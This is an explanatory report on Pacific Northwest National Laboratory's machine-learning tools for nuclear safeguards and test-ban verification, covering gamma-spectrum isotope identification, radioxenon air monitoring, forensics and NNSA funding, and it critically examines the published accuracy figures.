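# Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's machine learning for nuclear safeguards, nonproliferation and test-ban verification

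## What does the laboratory do in nuclear verification, and who pays for it?

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is a US Department of Energy laboratory in Richland, Washington. Battelle, a nonprofit research organisation, runs it for the department. One of its oldest lines of work is nuclear verification, which uses measurement and analysis to check whether states are keeping their promises about nuclear material and nuclear tests. Its researchers now build machine-learning tools for this work, using programs that infer rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them.

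The laboratory dates from 1965, but its nuclear knowledge began earlier, at the nearby Hanford plutonium works. PNNL says the region produced two-thirds of the US plutonium stockpile. Producing plutonium means irradiating uranium in a reactor, dissolving it and separating the products chemically, and workers had to measure radiation at every step to know what material they had. Because of that history and the very sensitive detectors it later developed, the laboratory has decades of radiation measurements to draw on. After the Cold War, PNNL staff helped governments in the former Soviet states secure nuclear material that was vulnerable to theft, and later worked on detection systems and international inspections.

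### Inspecting material and listening for explosions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna uses inspections, measurements and accounting to check that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use and to look for undeclared activity. These checks are called safeguards. Every state that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement. By June 2020, 175 states had one, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), an interim report by an expert committee.

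Under such an agreement, the IAEA verifies that nobody has diverted declared material from its declared peaceful use. But a state can account for all its declared material and still work on a bomb elsewhere. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had run an undeclared weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. More than 135 states have signed it.

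Much of the daily work resembles an audit. Inspectors count items, measure them, send small samples for laboratory analysis and compare the results with what the state declared. Cameras, seals and unattended instruments cover the time between visits. Inspectors also wipe surfaces in and around a plant, because the traces they collect can show, for example, how far the plant has enriched uranium. All this takes a great deal of labour, and the IAEA told the National Academies committee that its verification workload was rising. PNNL's researchers hope mainly that machine learning will save inspectors and analysts time.

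The test ban is a separate regime with its own organisation, the CTBTO. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) outlaws all nuclear explosions. Thirty years after it opened for signature, it is still not in force because all 44 states in its Annex 2 must first ratify it. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists nine that have not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty has wide support elsewhere, with 187 signatures and 178 ratifications according to the declaration of the September 2025 conference on the treaty, on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

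The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, therefore exists only as a preparatory commission, but its verification system already works. The International Monitoring System (IMS) will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete, and the CTBTO had certified 293 of the stations by the end of 2025. Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations detect energy from an explosion travelling through the ground, the sea and the air. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also measure radioxenon, four radioactive forms of xenon that can leak from an underground explosion. Seismic data can locate an underground blast, but only radioactive debris or gas can prove that it was nuclear. The noble gas systems that measure radioxenon are less complete than the rest of the network, with 26 of the 40 planned systems certified at the end of 2025.

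Very small tests are hard for the IMS to detect. According to *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the network can detect explosions above about 100 tons of TNT anywhere in the world, and smaller ones in some regions. The US government has accused Russia and China of tests far below that size, and in October 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to start testing "on an equal basis".

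### From gamma rays to a prediction

Most of PNNL's tools for identifying radioactive material start from a gamma spectrum. Many radioactive isotopes emit gamma rays, and each isotope emits them at its own fixed energies. When a gamma ray deposits energy in a detector, such as a crystal of very pure germanium, it produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the energy deposited. Electronics sort the pulses by size and count them to produce the spectrum, which shows the number of pulses at each energy. Gamma rays that deposit all their energy in the crystal form sharp peaks called photopeaks. Caesium-137 has one at 662 kiloelectronvolts (keV), and cobalt-60 has two, at 1,173 and 1,332 keV.

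A trained person can identify the isotopes in a clean spectrum with a table, but field measurements are rarely clean. Some gamma rays leave only part of their energy in the detector, forming a broad hump under the peaks. Shielding absorbs the lower-energy rays, soil and concrete add peaks, and a short measurement may collect so few counts that chance variation hides a small peak.

To train a model for this task, researchers need spectra labelled with the right answers. The model starts with arbitrary internal settings and makes a prediction. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts the settings slightly to reduce it, and this process repeats many times over the whole collection. The researchers then test the model on spectra they kept out of training.

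Training data with known answers is often scarce, so many groups simulate it. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues, who do not work at PNNL, simulated the spectra that an inspector would measure outside the steel vessel after a very small nuclear test, for 66 million combinations of test and measurement conditions. They trained models to estimate the size of the explosion from 82 ratios between peaks in each spectrum. The estimates were off by 12.4% on average for measurements made a month to a year after the test. Simulation is useful here because nobody could collect that many real spectra from secret explosions. But the 12.4% error was measured on simulated spectra, and models trained on simulations commonly lose accuracy on real measurements, a problem researchers call the sim-to-real gap.

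Some of PNNL's models are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, which are set by training. ExecutiveGov reported that the laboratory's director described a transformer for spotting diversion at a reprocessing plant. A transformer splits its input into parts, such as words or sensor readings, and turns each part into lists of numbers. It then calculates how much weight each part should give to every other part, a mechanism called attention. In the standard version, the weight that part *i* gives to part *j* is proportional to exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ/√*d*), where *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are lists of *d* numbers computed from the two parts, and the weights for each part add up to one. The new description of part *i* is the weighted average of all the parts. Training sets the numbers used to compute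 *q* and *k*, so the network learns which relations matter. For example, a peak at 1,173 keV in a gamma-ray spectrum means much more if there is another at 1,332 keV, and attention can pick up such a relation.

Studies in this field often report precision, recall and F1. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 samples contain suspicious material, and that a model flags 25 samples, of which 15 are suspicious. Its precision, the share of flagged samples that are suspicious, is 15/25, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of suspicious samples that it flagged, is 15/20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. Plain accuracy is misleading here because a model that never flagged anything would score 98%, close to this model's 98.5%.

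This problem is worse when suspicious samples are rare. If one sample in 10,000 is suspicious, a model that catches every real case and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones will raise about 100 false alarms for each true one, so its precision is about 1%.

### The money

The main sponsor is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and nonproliferation. Its Office of Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Research and Development (DNN R&D) pays for detection research and is the largest funder in the field, according to the National Academies committee. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the Department of Energy's budget justification to Congress for fiscal year 2027, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*.

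| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNN R&D, total | 777.9 | 808.8 | 819.0 |
| of which Proliferation Detection | 305.7 | 300.0 | 296.2 |
| of which Nuclear Detonation Detection | 309.5 | 309.0 | 318.4 |
| Nonproliferation and Arms Control | 227.0 | 212.0 | 214.5 |

These are national totals. PNNL shares the money with other laboratories and universities, and much of it goes to satellite sensors. AI has no separate budget line and falls mostly under Proliferation Detection, where the request is slightly down. The increase for Nuclear Detonation Detection is for work on detecting small, concealed tests of the kind that the US government accuses Russia and China of conducting.

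NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Safeguards, which supports the IAEA more directly, is part of the separate Nonproliferation and Arms Control programme. That programme now reports its spending under broader headings, so the safeguards share no longer appears on its own. In fiscal year 2020 that share was $56 million, and not all of it was for developing technology.

It matters which of the two offices pays, because DNN R&D's stated purpose is to give the United States its own means of monitoring foreign weapons programmes, with or without a treaty. A tool can serve that purpose without ever reaching an IAEA inspector or a CTBTO analyst.

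Some funding also comes from outside NNSA. PNNL's *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022), a feature article on several of the projects, credits NNSA, the Department of Defense and the Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science initiative, a PNNL programme for building AI systems whose reasoning scientists can interpret. Some of PNNL's early-stage work relies on Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD), a fund that national laboratories can spend on research of their own choosing.

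### What the sponsor wants from AI

DNN R&D set out its aims most fully at a February 2021 workshop, which more than 250 people attended online. The subject was "domain-aware" AI, meaning models that build in what specialists already know. One speaker, for example, rewired a neural network so that each base frequency connected only to its own harmonics. In *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop*, Borders, Glenski and colleagues (2021) argue that commercial AI is usually inadequate for this mission, mostly for reasons related to data.

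Attempts to build a bomb are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from, even though the volume of data that might contain a clue is enormous. The signals are faint, and the people producing them may be hiding them. Simulations and staged experiments can supply more examples, but they cannot cover every route to a weapon, and they differ from the places where the model will be used. This violates the usual assumption that training data and future data come from the same source. Mistakes can have serious consequences, since a conclusion may influence decisions about diplomacy, sanctions or military action.

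In PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021), PNNL scientist Mark Greaves illustrated the last point by noting that it does little harm if Amazon wrongly recommends a lawn mower. He said a system must at least explain its conclusions, so that people can check them and correct for gaps in its training. Explainability is therefore one of the office's five research areas, along with domain-aware methods, robust models, highly specialised systems, and the collection or generation of suitable data.

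Workshop participants did not entirely agree on which mistakes are worse. Angela Sheffield, who managed the office's data science research, said that decisions at this level leave little tolerance for false positives. Emma Hague, chief data scientist in an Energy Department intelligence division, said that analysts usually prefer high recall, which normally means accepting more false positives. Hague wanted developers and analysts to choose the balance together for each tool. That seems right, and it is a reason not to rely too much on an F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally.

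The report's boldest claim, that "purely data-driven techniques fail in proliferation detection", deserves some caution. Its authors work for the sponsor, NNSA, and two of its laboratories, PNNL and Idaho National Laboratory, which sell the expertise that the report says is needed. The organisers also chose the 22 technical talks from responses to a call for work on domain-aware methods, so the speakers were unlikely to argue that such methods are unnecessary. Elsewhere, the report calls data-driven methods only "insufficient". The argument about scarce examples is still persuasive, at least for radiation signals. It is weaker for text, where a model can now have broad knowledge from earlier training. Such models were far less capable in early 2021 than they are today.

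By April 2025 the programme's investments included foundation models (large models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks), AI agents and benchmarks for testing, according to *White Paper on Software Infrastructure for Advanced Nuclear Physics Computing* (Jacobs, Boehnlein and colleagues, 2025). The Department of Energy's 2027 budget request adds a plan to organise the data from DNN R&D's many projects so that the laboratories can train AI models on them.

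In 2021 DNN R&D asked for highly specialised systems, but it now also funds Steel Thread, a project of PNNL and four other national laboratories. The Steel Thread team wants one model with broad scientific ability that needs little retraining for each new use, though it still chooses the training data with nonproliferation in mind. The project's first product, SeisModal, is a foundation model that draws on data from more than 16,000 seismic events, according to PNNL's *Earthquake Data Provide Solid Footing for AI Foundation Science Model* (2026). Earthquakes suit a first attempt because their records are public, plentiful and of good quality, unlike records of secret weapons work. PNNL gave no accuracy figures when it announced the model.

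## Can machine learning identify radioactive materials from their gamma rays?

The spectrum of a single isotope is usually easy to read, but debris from nuclear fission contains many isotopes whose peaks overlap. Analysts start with software that looks for peaks and compares their energies with a library of known isotopes. They then refit the peaks the software handled badly, remove isotopes it wrongly suggested and occasionally add one it missed. This takes years to learn, and it is slow when there are many samples.

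PNNL's best results on measured spectra are in deciding which candidate nuclides to strike out. In *Improving Peak-Based Nuclide Identification in HPGe γ-Spectrometry with Machine Learning and SHAP* (2026), Emmons, Truax and colleagues trained models to make the same choices as the laboratory's analysts. They used about 1,600 spectra from PNNL's research in nuclear forensics, which tries to establish what a radioactive sample is, where it came from and what happened to it. The laboratory paid for the study from its LDRD fund.

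### Learning from the analysts' choices

The spectra came from tens of germanium detectors and contained more than 800 different combinations of 65 isotopes. A typical spectrum had about nine isotopes. Analysts had already fitted the peaks in each spectrum and listed the isotopes they identified, and their list served as the right answer.

The models used the area of each peak, meaning the number of counts in it, rather than the whole spectrum. Emmons and colleagues set up 359 energy bins to cover the important gamma rays of the 65 isotopes, and put each peak area into the bin with the nearest energy. The match had to be within 0.7 keV, or 1.0 keV for peaks at 600 keV and above. A peak at 311.7 keV, for example, would go into the bin for protactinium-233 at 311.9 keV. Bins with no matching peak stayed at zero.

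Some peaks are thousands of times larger than others, which makes training unstable, so the next step compresses the range. If *s*ᵢ is the peak area in bin *i*, the rescaled value *ŝ*ᵢ is

*s*′ᵢ = log₁₀[(*s*ᵢ + 1) / Σⱼ(*s*ⱼ + 1)]

*ŝ*ᵢ = 1 − *s*′ᵢ / min(*s*′)

If the peaks hold a million counts in total, an empty bin gets 0, a peak of 1,000 counts gets about 0.5 and a peak of 100,000 counts gets about 0.83, so the small peak still registers beside the large one.

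Emmons and colleagues then trained a separate boosted decision tree model for each isotope. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the input, such as whether the value in a certain bin exceeds 0.4. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors. For comparison, the team trained a single neural network for all 65 isotopes and a separate network for each. They also ran Genie 2000, a widely sold analysis program, with a library of the same 65 isotopes.

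The first test used spectra that the team had kept out of training. The second used 123 spectra from more recent experiments, so it was closer to how a laboratory would use such a model.

| | First test: recall | First test: precision | First test: F1 | Later spectra: recall | Later spectra: precision | Later spectra: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.956 | 0.978 | 0.967 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
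| One network per isotope | 0.936 | 0.969 | 0.952 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Single network | 0.938 | 0.957 | 0.947 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Genie 2000 | 0.955 | 0.748 | 0.839 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The trees had the best F1 both times, but on the later spectra they missed more real isotopes than Genie 2000 did. In a batch of samples with 100 isotopes to find, Genie 2000 would find 97 and add about 46 that are not there, while the trees would find 92 and add 8. The analyst would have about 38 fewer false identifications to remove, but the list would be missing five more real isotopes.

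That is probably a good trade-off for routine work. A treaty monitor might still prefer Genie's longer list, because a false suggestion wastes some of an analyst's time, whereas an analyst may never look for an isotope missing from the list. One missing fission product could be the important evidence. Emmons and colleagues describe the models' shorter list as "equally comprehensive", which is true of the first test but not of the later spectra. Developers could recover some of the missing isotopes by having the models report less likely ones too, but this would also produce more false suggestions.

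The figures also cover only the last part of the analyst's job. Experts had already found the peaks and separated the overlapping ones, which is slow work. Emmons and colleagues name automatic peak fitting as a possible next step.

### What the models rely on

The models avoid false suggestions mainly by using context. Cadmium-109, for example, has one useful gamma ray, at 88 keV, and lead gives off an X-ray of nearly the same energy. In the later spectra, Genie 2000 found every case of cadmium-109, but more than half of its reports of that isotope were wrong. The trees made no false reports but missed 16% of the real cases. The missed cases were in samples with stronger silver isotopes, a combination present in fewer than 10 of the 1,600 earlier spectra.

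To find out which peaks mattered, Emmons and colleagues used SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides a single prediction among the inputs:

*f*(*x*) = *φ*₀ + Σᵢ *φ*ᵢ

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for one isotope in spectrum *x*, and *φ*₀ is its average prediction over a reference set of spectra. Each *φ*ᵢ is how much bin *i* raises or lowers the prediction for this spectrum.

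Niobium-97 has a half-life of only about 72 minutes, so an analyst rarely finds it without its parent, zirconium-97, which decays into it. For a sample containing both, SHAP gave high values to the niobium peak and to the zirconium peak at 743 keV, so the network had learned a relation that a physicist would also use. On the later spectra, the trees and Genie 2000 both found 92% of the niobium-97, but 29% of Genie's identifications of it were false, compared with none of the trees'.

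Context can also mislead the models. In one spectrum, a model missed the niobium because the zirconium peak was missing from the input. In another, the models reported yttrium-93, which the analysts had not detected, because the spectrum contained strontium-91, zirconium-97 and sodium-24, which usually accompany it. Yttrium-93 appeared in only about 3% of the training spectra. Relying on such associations is a serious weakness for verification, since a covert programme might well produce a combination of isotopes that PNNL's past experiments did not. Emmons and colleagues tried repeating the rare examples during training, but the resulting models did worse on new spectra. The team now suggests adding realistic simulations. SHAP can help an expert notice such errors, but it does not detect them by itself, because it explains false predictions in the same way as true ones.

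### A large archive and a flattering number

PNNL has many more spectra than these. *Computer Analyst*, a poster by Archambault, Pierson and colleagues (2025) for a CTBTO conference, described an archive of more than 100,000 that trained spectroscopists analysed over several decades. Old records need a lot of preparation, however. For the poster's model, specialists cleaned and checked 1,120 spectra, about 1% of the archive, by hand. Archambault and colleagues trained a neural network on this data, and it identified 51 isotopes with an accuracy of 98.25%.

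That accuracy overstates how well the model identifies isotopes, because most isotopes are absent from most samples and the model gets credit for leaving them out. If the poster's figure is an average over all 51 isotopes, as is usual, the model gets 1.75% of its answers wrong, or about 0.9 mistakes per spectrum. The F1 scores of Emmons and colleagues are more informative because F1 gives no credit for correctly leaving out an isotope.

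The archive may become more useful if models can learn from spectra that nobody has labelled consistently. In *Dense Autoencoders, Clustering Techniques, and Semi-Supervised Learning for HPGe Gamma-Spectra*, Lonsway, Truax and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, neural networks that need no labels because they learn by compressing a spectrum into a short list of numbers and then trying to rebuild it. Grouping similar compressed spectra let the team sort the data and thin out the most common types. A model that identified 65 isotopes from the compressed spectra reached an F1 of 0.85, well short of the 0.97 that the trees achieved with expert-fitted peaks. The experts' preparation therefore still seems to help a lot.

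The CTBTO could use such models, since its radionuclide stations also have germanium detectors. Metz, Archambault and Pierson wrote in *Confidence building methods for implementation of machine learning tools* (2025) that models were learning from hundreds of thousands of spectra that experts at PNNL and the CTBTO had analysed. The three were still working out how to test whether the models were robust enough for operational use.

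It is also unclear whether machine learning beats the best conventional statistics. The only conventional program that Emmons and colleagues tested was Genie 2000, which uses the peaks in a spectrum. *Comparative study of machine learning and statistical methods for automatic identification* (Phan, Bobin and colleagues, France, 2025) tested a statistical method that treats the whole spectrum as a weighted sum of the known spectra of individual isotopes, plus random counting noise, and finds the most likely weights. On simulated spectra from a sodium iodide detector, this method identified every isotope correctly in 97.2% of cases, against 95.5% for the better of two neural-network approaches.

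The ranking changed when Phan and colleagues simulated up to a millimetre of steel around the source without adjusting either method. The statistical method then reported at least one false isotope in 12.2% of spectra, compared with about 4% for the networks. Once the team allowed for the steel in both methods, the statistical method did better again. Neural networks seem most attractive when the measurement conditions are poorly known. This is often the case in the field, but it also makes good training data hard to simulate.

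### From simulated spectra to real ones

Few organisations have an archive like PNNL's, and simulating spectra takes far less time and effort than building one. In *Sim-to-real supervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification*, Lalor, Adams and Hagen (2025) produced 1.4 million labelled spectra in under 15 minutes on a laptop. But a sim-to-real gap arises because simulations leave out or distort some of what a real detector picks up, such as traces of contamination, local background and radiation from the detector's own materials.

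Lalor, Panigrahy and Hagen (2026), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation for radioisotope identification in gamma spectroscopy*, used unlabeled real spectra to try to close the gap. They distinguish three ways real data can differ from simulated data. Let *x* be a spectrum and *y* the isotope that produced it.

- **Covariate shift:** Some kinds of spectra become more or less common, for example because more of the real sources are behind shielding. *P*(*x*) changes, but a given spectrum still points to the same isotope, so *P*(*y*|*x*) does not.
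- **Prior shift:** Some isotopes become more or less common. *P*(*y*) changes, but each isotope still produces the same range of spectra, so *P*(*x*|*y*) does not.
- **Concept shift:** The same isotope produces different spectra, for example because the detector or the background is different. *P*(*x*|*y*) itself changes.

Concept shift is the hardest kind of shift to correct without labels, because an algorithm can make real and simulated spectra look alike overall and still match one isotope's real spectra with another isotope's simulated ones.

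Lalor and colleagues first trained a transformer on labelled simulations. Its second-to-last layer turns each spectrum into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer uses these to choose an isotope. The team then continued the training with unlabelled real spectra as well, and penalised the network whenever the two sets of features differed. The penalty was the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

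MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *z*ᵢ′) + (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*w*ⱼ, *w*ⱼ′) − (2/*nm*) Σ *k*(*z*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ)

The *z*'s are the features of *n* simulated spectra, and the *w*'s are those of *m* real ones. Each sum runs over all pairs. The function *k* measures similarity and is close to 1 for nearly identical features and close to 0 for very different ones. The first two terms are the average similarity within each group, and the last is twice the average similarity between the groups. If the two groups have the same distribution, the terms cancel. If the groups are far apart, the last term is small and the penalty is large.

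Training minimises *L* + *λ*MMD², where *L* is the classification error on the simulated spectra and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. This trains the network to identify the simulated isotopes correctly and to produce similar features for real and simulated spectra. If this works, the last layer can apply what it learned from simulations to real spectra.

The real spectra came from handheld detectors and covered 32 isotopes, some behind steel, lead or polyethylene. The adjustment raised accuracy from 75.4% to 90.4% with a lanthanum bromide detector and from 74.9% to 90.5% with a sodium iodide detector. SHAP suggests why accuracy improved. In a potassium-40 spectrum, the unadjusted model relied on a 32 keV X-ray from the lanthanum bromide detector itself and confused it with the 40 keV X-rays of europium-152. After the adjustment, the model used potassium-40's own peak at 1,460 keV, and its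 accuracy for that isotope rose from 17% to 83%.

These gains are large, but the test was easy. Each spectrum contained one isotope with a strong signal, and a model trained on labelled real spectra scored 100%. Lalor and colleagues also tried a harder problem, estimating the proportions in mixtures of up to 14 isotopes. They simulated the training spectra with one program and the test spectra with another. On a scale where 1 is a perfect estimate, the MMD method raised the transformer's score only from 0.653 to 0.667, while training on labelled spectra from the second program gave 0.895. Forensic samples are usually mixtures, so this weaker result may better indicate how well the method would work on them.

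Choosing a method is also difficult. Lalor and colleagues compared seven, and with one of the others the same transformer scored 0.746 on the lanthanum bromide spectra, slightly worse than with no adjustment. They used labels for the test spectra to tell which methods worked, which a user with no labels at all could not do.

A small number of labelled spectra can greatly improve accuracy. In the precursor to this work, Lalor and colleagues took a transformer trained on simulated spectra and trained it further on 64 labelled real spectra. Its accuracy on the lanthanum bromide data reached 96%, compared with 75% for simulation alone and 80% for training from scratch on the same 64 spectra. Where labelling a few dozen measurements is possible, it is probably a better first step than relying on thousands of unlabelled ones. Lalor and colleagues also warn that a more accurate model is not necessarily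 better at detecting small amounts of an isotope, which neither study measured.

Outsiders cannot check the main results. The handheld-detector data is sensitive, so PNNL withheld it, along with the code and the best models for it. PNNL did publish the data and code for the experiment with two simulation programs.

### Tracing where a sample came from

Nuclear forensics also uses microscope images. When police seize uranium of unknown origin, its texture under an electron microscope can hold clues to how it was made. PNNL scientist Elizabeth Jurrus compared this to two people baking from the same recipe and getting different-looking cookies, PNNL reported. In *Uranium Oxide Synthetic Pathway Discernment through Unsupervised Morphological Analysis* (2021), Girard, Hagen and colleagues trained a neural network on unlabelled microscope images of uranium ore concentrate, the product of uranium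 mills. The network summarised each image as a list of numbers, from which the team could identify the type of concentrate and the chemical used to process it with 81.8% accuracy. They could also identify the microscope's magnification from the same numbers 76% of the time, so the numbers partly reflect how the image was taken, which could cause errors when laboratories use different settings.

PNNL also wants to speed up the chemical analysis of debris from a nuclear explosion, in which analysts must separate the elements before they can measure some of them. PNNL's *Scientists Investigate Use of AI to Speed Analysis of Nuclear Materials* (2025) credits generative AI and Microsoft's cloud computers with a first advance. Nic Uhnak, the radiochemist who led the study, called it "a baby step". But the underlying paper, Dinpajooh, Hightower and colleagues' *On the stability constants of metal–nitrate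 complexes in aqueous solutions* (2025), used quantum chemistry to calculate how strongly six metal ions bind to nitrate, and left the generative model to future work.

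## Can machine learning improve air monitoring for nuclear explosions and reactor releases?

The noble gas stations in the test-ban treaty's monitoring network, the IMS, measure only four isotopes, all of them radioactive xenon. Explosions are hard to detect this way because the amounts are tiny and civil nuclear facilities release the same isotopes. PNNL has applied machine learning to measuring the xenon more accurately, spotting faulty data from monitoring stations and detecting smaller releases from reactors. It has tested only the faulty-data tool on real measurements.

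### Why xenon is useful but ambiguous

Fission produces plenty of xenon, a noble gas that hardly reacts with anything. It can therefore escape from an underground cavity that traps most other fission products, and the wind can carry it a long way. The four isotopes also last long enough for distant stations to detect them, as Ely, Cooper and colleagues (2023) explain in *Next Generation Beta-Gamma Coincidence Detectors with Increased Capability*. Their half-lives range from about 9 hours for xenon-135 to 12 days for xenon-131m.

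Reactors and medical isotope plants produce the same xenon as nuclear explosions, by the same process. A PNNL report, *Categorization of Radioxenon* (2012), named medical isotope production as the main source of confusion and recommended machine learning to help sort the samples. Background xenon also varies widely by place and day. To understand it better, the CTBTO ran three transportable xenon measurement systems in Japan in 2025.

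The CTBTO's data centre flags a sample when its xenon level is unusual for that station, as Sarathi (2025) describes in *Noble Gas Anomaly Detection Methods Considering Civilian Backgrounds*. This works well where the air is normally clean, but near a medical isotope plant, a faint release from a nuclear test could look ordinary. One remedy is to predict what civil plants emit. Kalinowski, Auer and colleagues, including many PNNL staff, do this in *Applications in nuclear explosion monitoring using predictive source models for radioxenon discharges*, which uses emissions data to model releases from medical isotope plants and power reactors. Another remedy is to compare the amounts of the four xenon isotopes, since explosions and civil facilities tend to leave different mixtures, but this requires an accurate count of each isotope.

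### Counting electrons and gamma rays together

*Radioxenon net count calculations revisited* (Cooper, Auer and colleagues, 2019) describes how the stations measure radioxenon. A typical system, the Swedish SAUNA II, collects air for about 12 hours, extracts the xenon over 6 hours and then measures it for 12 hours. The gas sits in a hollow plastic cell that detects electrons, and a sodium iodide crystal around the cell detects gamma rays and X-rays.

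A decaying xenon atom usually emits an electron and a gamma ray or X-ray at almost the same moment. The system counts only such pairs, a technique called beta-gamma coincidence counting. This removes most of the background, because unrelated radiation rarely hits both detectors at once. It also helps detect isotopes that emit few gamma rays, such as xenon-131m. Only about 2% of xenon-131m decays emit a gamma ray, but more than half emit an electron and an X-ray together.

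Each pair becomes a point on a chart with the gamma-ray or X-ray energy on one axis and the electron energy on the other. The standard method draws rectangles on this chart, called regions of interest, and counts the points in each. PNNL's Xenon International system uses seven:

| What the region is for | Gamma-ray or X-ray energy (keV) | Electron energy (keV) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-214, a decay product of radon | 313–391 | 4–672 |
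| Xenon-135 | 220–280 | 4–830 |
| Xenon-133, from its gamma ray | 63–99 | 4–346 |
| Xenon-133, from its X-rays | 15–48 | 4–392 |
| Xenon-131m | 15–48 | 90–164 |
| Xenon-133m | 15–48 | 165–238 |
| Part of the xenon-133 X-ray region to leave out | 15–48 | 87–241 |

The difficulty is in the band from 15 to 48 keV, where three of the isotopes overlap. SAUNA II uses ten regions, seven of them in this band, and combines different regions depending on which isotopes seem to be present. This can make the count more precise, but Cooper and colleagues warn that it can also bias the result, because an isotope can be present without being detected.

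The program then subtracts everything in a region that does not belong to the isotope in question:

*N*(net) = *N*(gross) − *N* − *N*(interference) − *N*(memory)

Interference means counts from other isotopes. If a pure sample of xenon-135 puts 5 counts in the xenon-133 region for every 100 in its own, and an air sample has 40 counts in the xenon-135 region, the program subtracts 2 from the xenon-133 region. Memory is xenon from the previous sample that has soaked into the plastic. Up to 10% of a sample can remain this way, but a newer coating cuts that to less than 0.1%.

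Finally, the program converts net counts into radioactivity at the start of the measurement:

*A* = [*N*(net) / (*ε*ᵧ *ε*ᵦ *b*ᵧ *b*ᵦ)] × *λ* / (1 − e^(−*λT*))

The two *ε*'s are the chances of detecting the gamma ray and the electron, the two *b*'s are the shares of decays that emit them, *λ* is the isotope's decay rate and *T* is the counting time. Any error in the net count therefore causes a proportional error in the result.

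Cooper and colleagues, who included staff of PNNL, the CTBTO and NNSA, found several sources of error. If the detector's energy scale drifts, the points shift relative to the fixed rectangles. Neither version of the method subtracted interference from xenon-131m and xenon-133m, so laboratory tests had overestimated the amounts of some isotopes. The stations were also reporting more detections than expected statistically, which suggests false positives. The team proposed, among other changes, replacing the rectangles with ellipses that fit the shape of the peaks.

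### Letting a network draw the regions

Two of the PNNL members of that team later helped to build a neural network that does this. Powers-Luhn, Cooper and Mayer (2023), in *Neural-Network Based Isotope Estimation with Simultaneous Curve Fitting*, wanted a model that would not require "faith in a black-box model". They built it from forty two-dimensional Gaussians, which are smooth hills on the energy chart. A rectangle gives each point a weight of 1 inside it and 0 outside. Gaussian *k* gives a point with gamma energy *E*ᵧ and electron energy *E*ᵦ a weight that falls off gradually from its centre:

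*w*ₖ = exp[−(*E*ᵧ − *μ*ₖ)² / 2*σ*ₖ² − (*E*ᵦ − *ν*ₖ)² / 2*τ*ₖ²]

Here *μ*ₖ and *ν*ₖ are the centre of the hill, and *σ*ₖ and *τ*ₖ are its widths. The network adds up the weights of all the points under each hill, then estimates the counts from each isotope as a weighted sum of the forty totals. Some of the weights in this final sum are negative, so a hill can subtract counts as well as add them. Training sets the centres, the widths and the final weights, about 320 numbers for four isotopes, whereas comparable networks have hundreds of thousands. An analyst can plot the result on the same chart as the rectangles and see which points count towards which isotope.

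Powers-Luhn and colleagues simulated 31,000 charts for a detector like those at IMS stations. They used 80% for training, 10% for checking progress and 10% for the final test. For each isotope, the network's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, was at least 75% lower than the existing region-based method's.

A cut of that size would matter a great deal at a real station, but the simulated data were much easier to analyze than real air samples. The simulation had a constant background and no radon or lead, whereas real stations cannot remove all the radon, and its decay products leave counts all over the chart. The rival method was also simplified. It was a least-squares fit to the ten regions, without the separate background and memory measurements that a station uses. The network's estimates for xenon-135 and xenon-131m also had a bias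 that the team could not explain. Unlike random scatter, a bias does not shrink when more samples are averaged, and it would distort the isotope ratios that help to tell a nuclear test from a medical isotope plant.

It is also unclear how well the learned regions match the physics. In their poster's summary, Powers-Luhn and colleagues describe the Gaussians as "less closely linked" to the known emission peaks, but in the conclusions they write that the peaks "closely matched" the regions in earlier literature. The examples they describe do make sense. For xenon-133m, the network adds counts near an electron energy of 200 keV, and the isotope has a peak at 198.7 keV. For xenon-131m, it subtracts counts there and adds them at lower energies, near that isotope's own peaks. But a Gaussian has almost no influence far from its centre, so during training it can get stuck close to where it started.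 If the starting positions were near the known peaks, a good match would be weak evidence of what the network had learned.

The team suggested training on charts with deliberately shifted energies, so that the regions would tolerate drift. It also recommended more complex simulations, followed by a test on real calibration samples. PNNL does not appear to have published such a test since.

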